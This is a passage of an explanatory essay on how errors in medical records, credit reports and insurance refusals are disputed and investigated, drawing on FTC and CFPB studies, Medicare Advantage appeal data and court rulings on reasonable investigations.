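Many people who recognise a mistake do nothing about it. *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors* (Lam, Bourgeois and Dong, 2021) found that only about half of the patients and families who saw a serious mistake in a note had reported it. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, about 42% of patients took no action after finding an error or omission. Young people may be more passive. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*,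 a review, cites a survey in which 64% of adolescents who had found an error left it alone. Some of these errors were probably trivial, which would make inaction reasonable, but Lam and her co-authors asked specifically about serious ones.

Failed attempts to correct a record can also discourage people. One patient in the American survey told a clinician that the clinic had cancelled the appointments listed as missed, but the notes still made the patient look unreliable. Others were told that nobody could change the entry, or got no reply.

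Practical help seems to raise the dispute rate, which was higher in the FTC study, where an associate wrote the letter, than in the PERC study. Another approach is to let people object as they read. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* describes a system in which patients could attach comments to their own records. Of 1,655 comments, 590 concerned errors, gaps or disagreements, and patients commonly supplied the correction too, for example that the injured foot was the left one. The rest included many complaints about care, so such a system also needs someone to sort the comments.

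### Who disputes credit records

Judging by the flags, people with little money or experience of credit may dispute more than others. For car loans, student loans and store cards, Sandler found that people with a flagged account were about twice as likely as other borrowers to have had a score below 620 before they opened it. They were also generally younger. Of the people with a flagged car loan, 41% were between 30 and 44, compared with about 30% of those whose car loans had no flag.

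Flags also varied by neighbourhood. The table gives the share of accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 that had a flag at some point.

| Majority of residents | Car loans | Student loans | Credit cards | Store cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Black | 2.8% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Asian | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

The gap between majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods narrowed when Sandler allowed for age, credit score and local income, but it did not close.

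These patterns have at least three possible explanations. People with low scores may have more errors in their files. They may also learn of errors more often, because lenders refuse them more often and each refusal brings a notice. Or lenders may differ in how readily they flag a dispute. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Car loans in majority-Black neighbourhoods had dispute flags 3.5 times as often as those in majority-white ones. If errors were also 3.5 times as common there, residents of both would be disputing the same share of their errors. If errors were seven times as common, residents of the majority-Black neighbourhoods would be disputing only half as large a share.

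A dispute flag does not prove that an entry is wrong, because people sometimes dispute accurate entries and credit repair firms file disputes in bulk. The code also does not record what the customer objected to, which on a credit card may be a single charge.

Many disputes leave no flag in the sample. It contains one snapshot of each file per quarter, so a flag that a lender adds in April and removes in May does not appear in the June snapshot. A flag is also missed if the lender deletes the whole account between snapshots. Disputes about a name or address leave no flag because they do not concern a particular account, and a dispute sent only to another bureau may never reach the files of the bureau that supplied the sample.

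### After a refusal

When a bureau leaves an entry unchanged, a person with a sound case has to try again. About a year after the main study, the FTC had its researchers telephone participants to find out how many had done so. They tried to reach 179 people with at least one disputed item still on file, and reached 121.

Of the 121 people, 37 (31%) now accepted everything the bureaus had left in place. The other 84 still thought at least one item was wrong. Of these, 38 had continued their dispute or intended to, 42 planned to give up, and 4 were undecided. So 79 people had dropped the matter or were about to, and a bureau that took their silence as agreement would be wrong about more than half of them, the 42 who still believed their report contained an error.

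The 42 people were abandoning 93 disputes, since some had disputes with more than one bureau. For 40% of the disputes, they said the matter was unimportant or they were not interested in pursuing it. They cited lack of time for 23% and little hope of a change for 10%. For only 3%, their reason was that the entry might be correct.

Giving up on a dispute can be sensible, because disputing an error always takes effort and nobody can know beforehand how much a particular correction will help. In the main study, 37% of the people who got a correction saw no change in their score. But the same uncertainty will lead some people to abandon disputes that would have got them a cheaper loan.

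Poor communication probably made matters worse. The law requires bureaus to send the result of a dispute, but 49 of the 121 (40%) did not recall getting one. Of the 56 who did, about half said it gave no reason for leaving the item unchanged. Some people may have forgotten the notice after a year, and the interviewers suspected that some had thrown it away as junk mail, which would still be a failure of the notice, though a milder one. Each bureau had its own layout, and participants often could not work out what had changed. The interviewers also thought people needed to know that adding a statement to the file does not offset the disputed item in the score.

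The share of people who came to accept the bureaus' decisions is uncertain because the researchers failed to reach 58 participants. It would be 53% if all 58 had come to accept the decisions and 21% if none had. All the participants also had expert help in choosing what to dispute. People without that help might be mistaken more often and give up sooner.

### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

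Health insurance is a useful comparison because a refused treatment does not go ahead, so the patient can hardly overlook the refusal. In 2024, about 33 million members of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, had a private version called Medicare Advantage. Its insurers require doctors to get approval for many treatments in advance. If an insurer refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal to that insurer.

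Most people evidently do not contest a decision they know about, even when the odds are good. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. That amounts to about 380,000 reversals, or 9.3% of all refusals.

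The latest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The six largest insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The new figure leaves out urgent requests and covers fewer insurers than the earlier one, so comparing them does not show that appeals have become less successful. Insurers may publish this percentage without the number of appeals, so the published figures alone do not show whether the 67% covers most refusals or only a few.

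Some refusals of treatment result from bad inputs. An insurer may lack a document that would justify the treatment, or overlook one that it has. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the federal health department, describes an insurer that refused a Botox injection for incontinence on the grounds that it had no information on the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the records were already in its file.

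The patients who appealed were almost certainly not a random sample of those refused, so the 80.7% success rate for appeals cannot be taken as the share of all refusals that were wrong. Patients are more likely to appeal when the treatment matters, when their doctor will support them and when the case looks strong. The appeals data alone are consistent with about 9% of all refusals being wrong, if every uncontested refusal was right, and with about 81%, if uncontested refusals were wrong as often as contested ones.

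Only checking refusals chosen regardless of whether anyone appealed them can narrow this range. HHS OIG did this with a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It excluded those outside the scope of the review and had billing experts and, where necessary, doctors examine the files. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report from the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The periods differ and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for treatment already given, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

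A low error rate among unappealed refusals can still mean a large number of errors. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused advance approval 1.5 million times and reversed 86,193 of those refusals after an appeal. If 13% were wrong in that year too, there were about 195,000 wrong refusals, and appeals corrected at most 44% of them. About 109,000 would have remained among the 1.4 million refusals that were uncontested or upheld, a rate of roughly 8%. The success rate of appeals would then have been nine or ten times the chance that an uncontested refusal was wrong.

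Success rates also depend on the procedure. An insurer may reverse a refusal on appeal because the doctor has sent better paperwork, in which case the first decision was reasonable given the evidence the insurer had. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. Private Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes) and private plans in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no automatic outside review. Their success rates for 2025 were 47% and 43% respectively.

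Appeal success rates also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers admission to nursing facilities after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. According to the American Hospital Association, appeals succeeded in 36% of cases for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities. The 95% rate makes it hard to believe that the 82% of nursing-facility refusals that nobody appealed were all sound, and the inspector general raised the same concern. That is a good reason to sample the uncontested refusals, because the success rate of appeals doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

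### What only the person knows, and what the person cannot see

One great advantage of relying on the person affected is that they know some facts that are not written down anywhere else. A pianist in the survey by Bell and colleagues saw a doctor about hand pain, then found a note saying there was none. Another patient had been sober for six years, but the record still mentioned social drinking. Others said their notes described physical examinations that had never taken place. An auditor comparing databases would have found nothing wrong in these cases, because the doctor's note is itself the source record.

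Many of the errors patients report are valid, though patients can be mistaken or remember a visit differently from the doctor. Health Data Management's *OpenNotes online reporting tool enhances patient engagement, safety* describes an earlier trial in which clinicians reviewed the possible mistakes that patients had reported and judged 64% to be definite or possible safety concerns. Patients also have the time and motivation to read closely. One noticed that a summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes when the full pathology report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the patient said the correction changed the treatment.

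Relying on the affected person to find errors does little about errors that favor them, such as a default missing from a credit file. Patients have a stronger incentive to correct their medical records, since a wrong allergy or dose is dangerous whichever way it is wrong, but a patient may still be glad that a note leaves out heavy drinking.

Relying on the affected person to find errors does nothing about records and scores that people do not know exist. If an agency uses a secret score to choose whom to investigate, the people affected do not learn that a record counted, so the rates at later steps in the chain no longer matter. Disclosing only the score would hardly help, because people cannot compare a number like 640 with anything they know about their own lives. They can check an entry such as "30 days late in March" against a bank statement.

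Other errors are visible to the person affected but look normal. If a laboratory swapped two patients' blood results and both were within the normal range, for example, neither patient would have reason to object. By contrast, one woman in the American survey knew at once that a note was about somebody else because it described her as a man with a history of binge drinking.

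## What happens when a dispute is investigated

Suppose Ana Morales has spotted the false late payment on her report and written to the bureau. The outcome depends on whether anyone checks her bank statement or traces the payment through the card issuer's records.

In 2011, people contacted the three nationwide credit bureaus about 8 million times to dispute between 32 and 38 million items, according to the CFPB's 2012 study. In its January 2025 order against Equifax, the CFPB put the company's load at about 765,000 disputes a month. At ten minutes per dispute, Equifax would need roughly 800 full-time clerks to handle them all, but the bureaus have automated most of the work instead.

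### From a letter to a two-digit code

The bureaus and furnishers exchange disputes through a shared network called e-OSCAR, short for Online Solution for Complete and Accurate Reporting. Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and a smaller bureau, Innovis, own the network, which dates from 1993. By 2011 it connected them to 16,000 furnishers. The CFPB's 2012 study describes how a dispute passed through it at the time.

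Ana might have written that she paid on 12 March but the card issuer credited a stranger, and enclosed her bank statement. A clerk at the bureau would have reduced this to one or two numeric codes from a list of 29. Some codes were specific, such as the one for an account that belonged to someone with a similar name. Another meant only that the consumer said the information was inaccurate. None of the codes covered a payment credited to the wrong account, so the clerk would probably have filed Ana's letter as a dispute about payment history. People who filed disputes online picked the codes themselves.

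The bureau's software then checked whether it could settle the dispute without the furnisher. It might accept a corrected address, for example, or reject a dispute that repeated an earlier one. The bureaus settled about 15% of disputes this way and sent the other 85% to furnishers.

The furnisher received an electronic form called an automated credit dispute verification (ACDV). It contained the codes, the account data and up to 255 characters of explanation, though only 26% of the forms had any explanation. The bureau generally did not forward documents, so Ana's bank statement, the best evidence in the case, would never have reached the card issuer. Industry sources attributed this to technical limits, privacy concerns and the difficulty of telling whether a document was genuine, and the bureaus maintained that the codes summarised most disputes fairly. The form that Equifax sends can now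 include attachments.

An employee at the furnisher typically compared the form with the company's electronic records and chose one of four replies: confirm the entry as accurate, change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud. The card issuer's ledger shows no March payment from Ana, so the employee would confirm the late payment, and the bureau's software would leave her file unchanged. If the employee had changed or deleted the entry, e-OSCAR would have sent copies of the reply to every other bureau the issuer reports to.

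The industry's own figures for how these disputes ended appear in the CFPB study.

| Outcome | 2002 | 2004 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher changed the entry | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Furnisher confirmed the entry | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Furnisher had the entry deleted | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Bureau deleted the entry because no reply came in time | 16% | 6% | 4% |

According to the table, more than three-quarters of disputes in 2011 led to some change. But many large furnishers automatically send the latest balance whenever a dispute arrives, and this counts as a change even if the disputed late payment stays on file, so the table doesn't show how many people got what they asked for. The last row is easier to interpret and shows that furnishers became much better at replying within the deadline, so fewer people won by default.

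Bureaus handled disputes about public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments, differently. A bureau could send one of up to 24 codes to a LexisNexis company, which looked up the record again and reported whether its status had changed. The company found the record in 99.5% of cases. In 60% to 70% of these disputes, however, the consumer complained that the record belonged to someone else, and the company did not check whether the bureau had attached it to the right person.

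### What the CFPB found at Equifax

The CFPB's 2025 order against Equifax is the fullest recent account of a bureau's dispute process and covers practices from October 2017. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has ruled on them. The CFPB had reviewed the company's internal policies and systems, which gave it far more detail than an outsider could have compiled.

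Equifax lost information about disputes when it first recorded them. People who complained through its website chose from a menu of descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the company's internal codes, with little guidance on which to pick. Staff who handled letters and calls had more codes, but Equifax's procedures encouraged them to use a few generic ones. The explanations staff added for the furnisher were sometimes "high-level, cryptic or garbled".

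The furnisher could send even less information in return, only a two-digit code and any new account data, with no space to describe what it had checked. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax acted on the reply without any review, even when the customer's documents contradicted the furnisher. Automated rules caught some nonsensical replies, such as those that conflicted with other data in Equifax's systems, but missed others. Equifax also had no way to consider a furnisher's record of unreliable replies when handling an individual dispute.

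Equifax had a policy for reading customers' documents, but its staff did not look at most of those submitted online. The policy accepted only certain kinds of document, and generally required them to show the person's name, address and full account number. A genuine letter could fail because it showed only part of the account number. Equifax did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their evidence, so someone like Ana could send the same bank statement three times without learning what was wrong with it.

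Once a person had disputed an item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax's policy was to treat further disputes as frivolous unless they contained new information. This is reasonable for someone who keeps contesting a genuine debt but not for someone whose first dispute failed because nobody read the enclosed documents, and Equifax had no effective process for telling the two apart.

In bankruptcy disputes, Equifax relied on an outside vendor's automated search. Until February 2023 it generally did not pass on the customer's documents, and its policies did not provide for staff to check PACER, the federal courts' inexpensive online records service. As a result, Equifax sometimes kept bankruptcies it should have deleted and sometimes deleted ones it should have kept.

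Many people could not tell what had happened to their dispute. In some letters, Equifax told people both that it had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted it. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people received letters telling them that an investigation was still under way when it had finished. In 2020 Equifax discovered that it had told roughly 50,000 people that their bankruptcy was "discharged", meaning the court had released them from debts, when the court had dismissed the case. The letters also did not show the disputed entry before and after the change. This confusion may help explain why so many participants in the FTC's follow-up study could not recall a result or work out what it meant.

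In the order, the CFPB asserts that the failures harmed millions of consumers, but it doesn't estimate how often Equifax reached the wrong answer. A bureau that accepts every furnisher's reply without reading it will still be right whenever the furnisher is right. To measure the damage, someone would have to properly investigate a random sample of rejected disputes, as the health department's inspector general did with refused treatments.

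### The lawsuit against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, ten days before it filed the Equifax order, and accused the company of "sham investigations". As in the Equifax case, the CFPB claims that Experian failed to pass on what customers had sent, accepted furnishers' replies even when they were obviously improbable, and sent out results that were confusing or wrong. The suit also alleges that deleted items reappeared under another company's name.

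Experian rejects the accusations. In April 2025 it asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it an untimely "attempt to legislate through enforcement", according to the legal news service Law360. The following month the judge let the claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act go ahead but dismissed those under a separate ban on unfair practices, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The court also found some claims too old. The two sides then argued for months over whether an agreement to extend the deadline bound the right Experian company. In October 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the CFPB's revised complaint, which again included claims of unfair practices.

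In March 2025 the CFPB asked to pause the suit so that its new acting director could review it, and the judge refused. The CFPB dropped six other credit-reporting cases but kept this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey. The latest ruling listed on the agency's case page, CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, came on 26 January 2026. It removed one of Experian's defences, that the agency had waited unfairly long to sue, and left the others in place, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). According to the case page, both sides are still gathering evidence, and none of the rulings listed there decides whether the allegations are true.

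The 2012 study, which made no accusations, already reported that all three bureaus generally did whatever the furnisher told them to do. This practice is less disputed than the suit might suggest, and the remaining disagreement is about whether it is good enough.

### Why a furnisher's confirmation is weak evidence

A confirmation is useful only to the extent that the furnisher would have given a different reply if the entry had been wrong. Some invented rates show how much this matters. Take 1,000 disputed entries, of which 500 are wrong. Suppose that furnishers confirm 95% of the correct entries and 70% of the wrong ones. They will confirm 475 correct entries and 350 wrong ones, 825 in all. The chance that a confirmed entry is nevertheless wrong is

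350 / (350 + 475) ≈ 42%.

Before the investigation, the chance that an entry was wrong was 50%, so the furnisher's confirmation has hardly reduced it. Suppose someone checks the same entries against independent evidence and confirms only 5% of the wrong ones. That check confirms 475 correct entries and 25 wrong ones, so the chance that a confirmed entry is wrong falls to 5%. Both checks confirm the same share of correct entries, so the difference comes entirely from how many wrong entries each one confirms.

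Repeating a weak check doesn't help if the furnisher looks at the same ledger each time. A bureau that treated four such confirmations as independent would calculate that the chance of error had fallen to about 23%, when it was still 42%.

A furnisher's reply is much more informative when the furnisher admits a mistake. With the same rates, furnishers would reject 150 of the wrong entries and 25 of the correct ones, so an entry they reject has an 86% chance of being wrong. A bureau therefore has good reason to automatically make the corrections a furnisher asks for, but much less reason to automatically accept its confirmations. Reviewing only the confirmations would also cost less than reviewing every dispute. If furnishers confirm 22% of disputes, as in the 2011 figures, spending ten minutes on each confirmation would take about 175 full-time clerks at Equifax's volume, instead of 800.

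The 70% is an assumption, and the real figure must vary with the type of error. If a balance was garbled on its way from the lender to the bureau, asking the lender works well because its ledger will show the right number. In Ana's case the ledger is wrong, so an employee who checks it will almost always confirm the error. Asking the lender works nearly as badly for mixed files, because a lender asked about a stranger's debt can truthfully answer that the debt exists and is overdue. The CFPB warned in 2012 that furnishers were likely to confirm accounts that a bureau had put in the wrong person's file.

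The ledger can also be correct but leave out the fact that matters. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes a CFPB order against American Honda Finance. The company had let customers postpone car payments during the COVID-19 pandemic and promised to keep reporting them as up to date, but then reported customers who used the offer as delinquent. Anyone who checked only whether a payment had arrived would have found none and confirmed the delinquency. The company agreed to pay customers $10.3 million.

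Official records have the same weakness. Foley's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely on Official ...* (2026) summarises a case in which a state court website had treated twin brothers as one person, and a screening company's report listed one brother's speeding ticket under the other's name. The appeals court ruled that the company had acted reasonably in relying on the site. The case was about compiling a report, not investigating a dispute, but checking the same website again would only have repeated the mistake.

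An independent check can be simple, but it has to use evidence that the original error could not have affected. Ana's bank statement is such evidence because the bank produced it without any input from the card issuer's ledger. For a bankruptcy, the court's docket is independent of the vendor's database. When someone claims that a debt belongs to a stranger, the date of birth and signature on the original application may settle the dispute, if the lender still has the application.

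### What the law counts as a reasonable investigation

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a bureau's reinvestigation to be reasonable but does not say what that involves, so the courts have had to decide. In an early landmark case, *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), a student said that someone else had obtained credit cards in her name. TransUnion had checked with the card companies and kept the debts on her file. The trial judge ruled for TransUnion, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision and held that a bureau may have to do more than repeat what its source tells it. How much more depends on whether the bureau has reason to doubt the source, and on the cost of checking compared with the harm an error could do.

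The Fourth Circuit applied similar reasoning to furnishers in *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004). A bank had insisted that a woman was jointly liable for a credit card, based on a computer record and without looking for the original application. The court held that the duty to investigate requires a genuine inquiry, not a cursory look. The advocacy group Public Citizen relies on the decision in its *Opening Brief* (2026), filed with the same court in July.

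Bureaus reply that they cannot settle many disputes by looking up facts. In *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication*, Sarvadi (2026), a partner at the law firm Hudson Cook, defends this position by pointing out that a bureau cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. If a buyer refuses to pay for a faulty sofa and the shop insists on its money, a bureau that sided with either would be deciding a legal dispute without hearing the evidence, over a contract to which it is not a party. The Ninth Circuit took this view in 2010, holding that whether a borrower has a valid defence against a creditor is a matter for a court. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 2020 that bureaus are neither qualified nor obliged to settle legal questions.

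The argument is strong in a dispute about sofas, but applied too broadly, it would let a company avoid almost any dispute by calling it legal. Since 2023, several appeals courts have adopted a narrower test, which lets a consumer sue over an entry only if the error is "objectively and readily verifiable". A wrong balance or date qualifies, and so does a legal question with a plain answer, but not one that would take a trial to resolve.

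The test has helped some consumers. In a case decided by the Fourth Circuit (2025), the debt collector Carter-Young had investigated a former tenant's dispute only by asking the landlord whether the debt existed. The trial court dismissed the tenant's claim because her objections were legal. The appeals court disagreed with that reasoning because a collector may be able to verify a legal point as readily as a factual one. Courts also expect more of furnishers than of bureaus, since furnishers hold the account and deal with the customer.

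Disputes are hardest to resolve when nobody can readily establish the truth. The act's rule on unverifiable items seems to place the burden of uncertainty on the companies, but in lawsuits the courts have placed it largely on the consumer. Mariott's *Fifth Circuit Sides with Credit Reporting Agencies in FCRA Dispute* describes a cardholder who argued that a bureau could not have verified a debt whose validity was still in dispute, and so had to delete it. The court rejected the argument, which would have let anyone remove a genuine debt for years by contesting it.

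*Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc*, which the Tenth Circuit decided in July 2026, concerned a dispute that a debt collector had investigated for several months. Robbin Ward lived in Colorado. His daughter used his driving licence and Social Security number to rent a home in Texas in his name, and left rent unpaid. Ward told the collector that an unknown person had stolen his identity, and sent an identity theft report with evidence of where he lived and worked. The collector found that the licence on the application was his and that his daughter worked for the employer named on the pay slips, and it went on reporting the debt. A jury found the investigation negligent and awarded Ward $500,000 for emotional distress.

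The appeals court overturned the verdict. It reasoned that a careless investigation does the consumer no harm if the entry is accurate, so the consumer must first prove that the entry was wrong. The consumer must also prove it with facts the furnisher could readily have verified. The collector could judge whether Ward had known of his daughter's plan, or had protected her afterwards, only by deciding whether he was telling the truth, and it had no objective way to do that. Evidence that emerged later, including online videos of the daughter living in the property, did not count because the collector did not have it at the time.

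The trial judge had reasoned instead that whether Ward took part in the application is a matter of fact. Both courts have a point. A collector can't be expected to detect every lie within a family, and a rule requiring it to believe every claim of identity theft would be easy to abuse. But under the appeals court's rule, an entry can be false without being "inaccurate" in the sense that allows a consumer to sue. Victims of skilful fraud are the most likely to be left unable to sue, because they have the least evidence to offer. Federal agencies can still enforce the act's separate limits on reporting debts that someone has identified as resulting from identity theft, but individuals cannot.

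Another 2026 ruling, the Eighth Circuit's *Johnson v. Freedom Mortgage Corporation*, matters more for disputes like Ana's. A couple had posted a cheque for their May mortgage payment without writing the loan number on it. The lender had 34 customers named Samantha Johnson, and the cheque was for 88 cents more than the payment due, so the lender didn't know whose account to credit. It reported the payment as late. The couple wrote to the bureaus but said only that they had made every payment on time. The lender checked its account history and notes, and confirmed the entry.

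The court held that this was enough, because a furnisher need investigate only the dispute that the bureau describes to it. In this case the bureaus had forwarded the couple's letters, which were themselves vague. But the same principle would apply if a customer wrote a detailed letter and the bureau reduced it to a code for "inaccurate information". The law would then require less of the furnisher's investigation because the bureau had passed on too little. Ana can get some protection by giving the date and amount of her payment, enclosing her statement and sending the same material to the card issuer. She still has to dispute the entry through a bureau, because if she complains only to the issuer, she cannot sue it under these provisions for investigating badly.

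Courts also differ on whether consumers can sue over entries that are literally true but misleading. Some allow claims if an entry creates a materially false impression, and the Eighth Circuit left the question open. Consumers often lose these cases anyway. Jones Day's *Experian wins Ninth Circuit decision affirming summary judgment victory in FCRA dispute* (2026), written by Experian's lawyers, describes the case of a woman whose report listed her husband's medical debt as a joint account. The court accepted the label because state law on married couples' property made her liable for the whole debt. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026) describes a claim rejected in July 2026 about a mortgage that the borrower had ended by handing over the house. Her report recorded the handover and her later bankruptcy discharge, but also showed a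 balance of $145,952 and a further payment due in 2055. The court found no factual inaccuracy in the report.

### AI and the handling of disputes

The automation that the CFPB described at Equifax consists of menus, codes and fixed rules, not AI that can read a letter and weigh the evidence. On the consumers' side, AI is already adding to complaints. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that consumer protection cases in the federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, according to the legal analytics company Lex Machina. Credit reporting disputes contributed to the rise, and Lex Machina sees no sign of it slowing as AI tools prompt more complaints.

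AI could also change what counts as a reasonable investigation under the law. Under *Cushman*, a bureau's duty depends partly on what a check would cost. Ten minutes of a clerk's time on each of 765,000 disputes a month is expensive. Software that can read a bank statement, compare it with the furnisher's reply and pass any contradictions to a person would make the same check much cheaper. A bureau would then find it harder to justify not reading the statement.

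The gain would depend on which evidence the software used. Even if it summarized Ana's letter perfectly and sent the summary to the card issuer, the issuer would still rely on its faulty ledger and confirm the wrong information. If the software accepted that reply, Ana would get the same wrong answer sooner, perhaps with a more convincing explanation.

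## Why companies correct errors, or do not

If someone at the bureau reads Ana Morales's bank statement and traces her March payment, the bureau pays for the work and earns nothing from it. Most of its revenue comes from lenders and other businesses that buy reports. Ana also cannot take her file to a competitor. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) points out that people do not choose to join the credit reporting system and cannot leave it when the service is poor.

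Lenders want accurate data, which gives the bureaus some reason to care about errors. But a lender mainly needs scores that are right on average over thousands of loans, and a false late payment in one file hardly affects that. Large lenders also supply the data voluntarily, so a bureau that demanded more careful investigations from them would risk annoying companies that are both its customers and its suppliers.

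The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a proper check costs $5 more than a quick one, and in one dispute out of five it corrects an error that the quick one would have missed. Each extra correction then costs the bureau $25. If one uncorrected error in 2,000 leads to a lawsuit, and a lawsuit costs $20,000, leaving an error in place costs the bureau $10 on average, so the quick check is cheaper. If three times as many people sued, that average would rise to $30, and the proper check would be cheaper. Ana might pay thousands of dollars in extra interest, but this adds to the bureau's costs only if she can make the bureau pay for it.

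A congressional inquiry obtained figures on the resources that the credit bureaus put into correcting errors. Clyburn (2022), the chairman of a House subcommittee, reported them in a letter to the CFPB.

| 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed items | 36.2 million | 37.4 million | 37.9 million |
| Staff handling disputes and complaints | 1,040 | 730, plus 44 for CFPB complaints | 171 |
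| Staff time per disputed item | about 69 seconds | about 21 seconds | no figure |
| Disputed information left unchanged | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Disputed information deleted | 5% | 5% | 24% |

TransUnion's 171 workers had about 222,000 disputed items each, or one every 32 seconds in a 2,000-hour working year. Software and furnishers handled much of the work, so the workers did not examine every item. A spokesperson told the news organisation ProPublica (2026) that TransUnion has since added staff, but would not say how many.

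Equifax had six times as many staff as TransUnion for a similar number of items, yet the two left about the same share unchanged. Extra staff may add little if the furnisher's answer decides the case. TransUnion deleted almost five times as large a share as either of the other bureaus, which could mean it saves labour by deleting entries it would otherwise have to examine. The figures do not show which bureau was right more often.

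### Relief rates under pressure and without it

The CFPB forwards complaints from the public to the companies, which have 60 days to give a final response and must label the outcome. The *relief rate* is the share of complaints that a company reports closing with a correction or other remedy. Regulatory pressure on the bureaus has risen and fallen since 2019, so changes in the relief rate give rough evidence of whether pressure produces corrections. The figures up to 2022 come from the CFPB, and the later ones come from ProPublica's analysis of the agency's data, published in March 2026.

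| Year | Complaints that the bureaus reported closing with relief |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25% at the three bureaus together |
| 2021 | Under 2% at the three together |
| 2022 | Most at TransUnion, nearly half at Experian, almost none at Equifax |
| 2024 | Nearly 20% at Experian |
| 2025 | Under 1% at Experian; by October, TransUnion gave relief about half as often as before; no similar fall at Equifax |

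The CFPB's figures are for "covered" complaints, which come from people who said they had already tried to fix the error with the credit bureau. ProPublica's figures seem to include all kinds of complaints, so small differences between the two mean little. Clyburn gives a figure of 4.1% for 2021, based partly on a different CFPB report.

By late 2020 the bureaus were closing most complaints within a few days, too quickly to have investigated them. They sent many people a form letter saying that they suspected a third party had written the complaint, or that they would pass the matter to their disputes department. In a January 2022 report, the CFPB accused the bureaus of failing in their legal duties. The agency later used a statistical method to date the change in their behaviour to the last week of December 2021 at Experian, the first week of January 2022 at TransUnion and late April at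 Equifax. By August 2022, nearly 64% of complaints were taking 30 days or more. The number of complaints had levelled off but not fallen, so a lighter workload cannot explain the improvement.

The relief rate also depends on how companies label their responses. Equifax reported almost no relief in 2022, although its letters often told people that it had changed their files. To compare the bureaus, the CFPB looked at complaints with identical text and attachments that people had sent to all three on the same day in July 2022. Equifax reported relief in 53 of 8,693 cases, but 4,415 of its responses, or 51%, contained wording that suggested a change. Experian reported relief in 29% of its cases and TransUnion in 45%.

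Labelling also made the earlier fall, to under 2%, look like a larger loss of corrections than it was. Equifax closed many complaints by saying it would treat them as disputes, and it did not tell the CFPB the results. According to Clyburn, Equifax eventually updated or deleted 35% of the items in the complaints it handled this way in 2021. Disputes sent directly to the bureaus were at least 22 times as numerous as CFPB complaints, and their results barely changed between 2019 and 2021.

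A company may respond to a correction request by making the wrong change. One complainant in the CFPB's report had asked Equifax to remove old addresses. Equifax reported updating the address, but the complainant said it had deleted the correct one and kept the wrong one.

### What happened when the regulator withdrew

In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, took over the CFPB and ordered nearly all its work to stop. The agency dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion that month. According to ProPublica, it had also approved a separate action in July 2024 over TransUnion's handling of disputes but never brought it, and settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration. Relief for consumers who complained about TransUnion began to fall sharply in the summer. Equifax, which was under a binding CFPB order, mostly kept up with the rising number of complaints.

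This pattern fits the explanation that companies correct errors when a regulator might punish them and stop when it won't. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus put in any effort. Equifax is a useful comparison because all three companies faced the same rush of complaints, often from the same people.

But a comparison of three companies is weak evidence, and some details do not fit well. Experian's rate had already dropped from nearly half in 2022 to nearly 20% in 2024, while the CFPB was still active. The rate fell again in 2025, even though the agency's lawsuit against Experian continued throughout the year. The Equifax order did not specifically mention CFPB complaints, although a company that improves its dispute process under supervision may well improve its complaint handling too.

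Experian told ProPublica that it investigates "all legitimate" complaints, but did not answer specific questions about the decline. TransUnion attributed its own decline to a new process that sends third-party complaints with insufficient documentation to an internal channel. Results from that channel are not public, so the relief rate may leave out some corrections.

### The industry's explanation: mass-filed disputes

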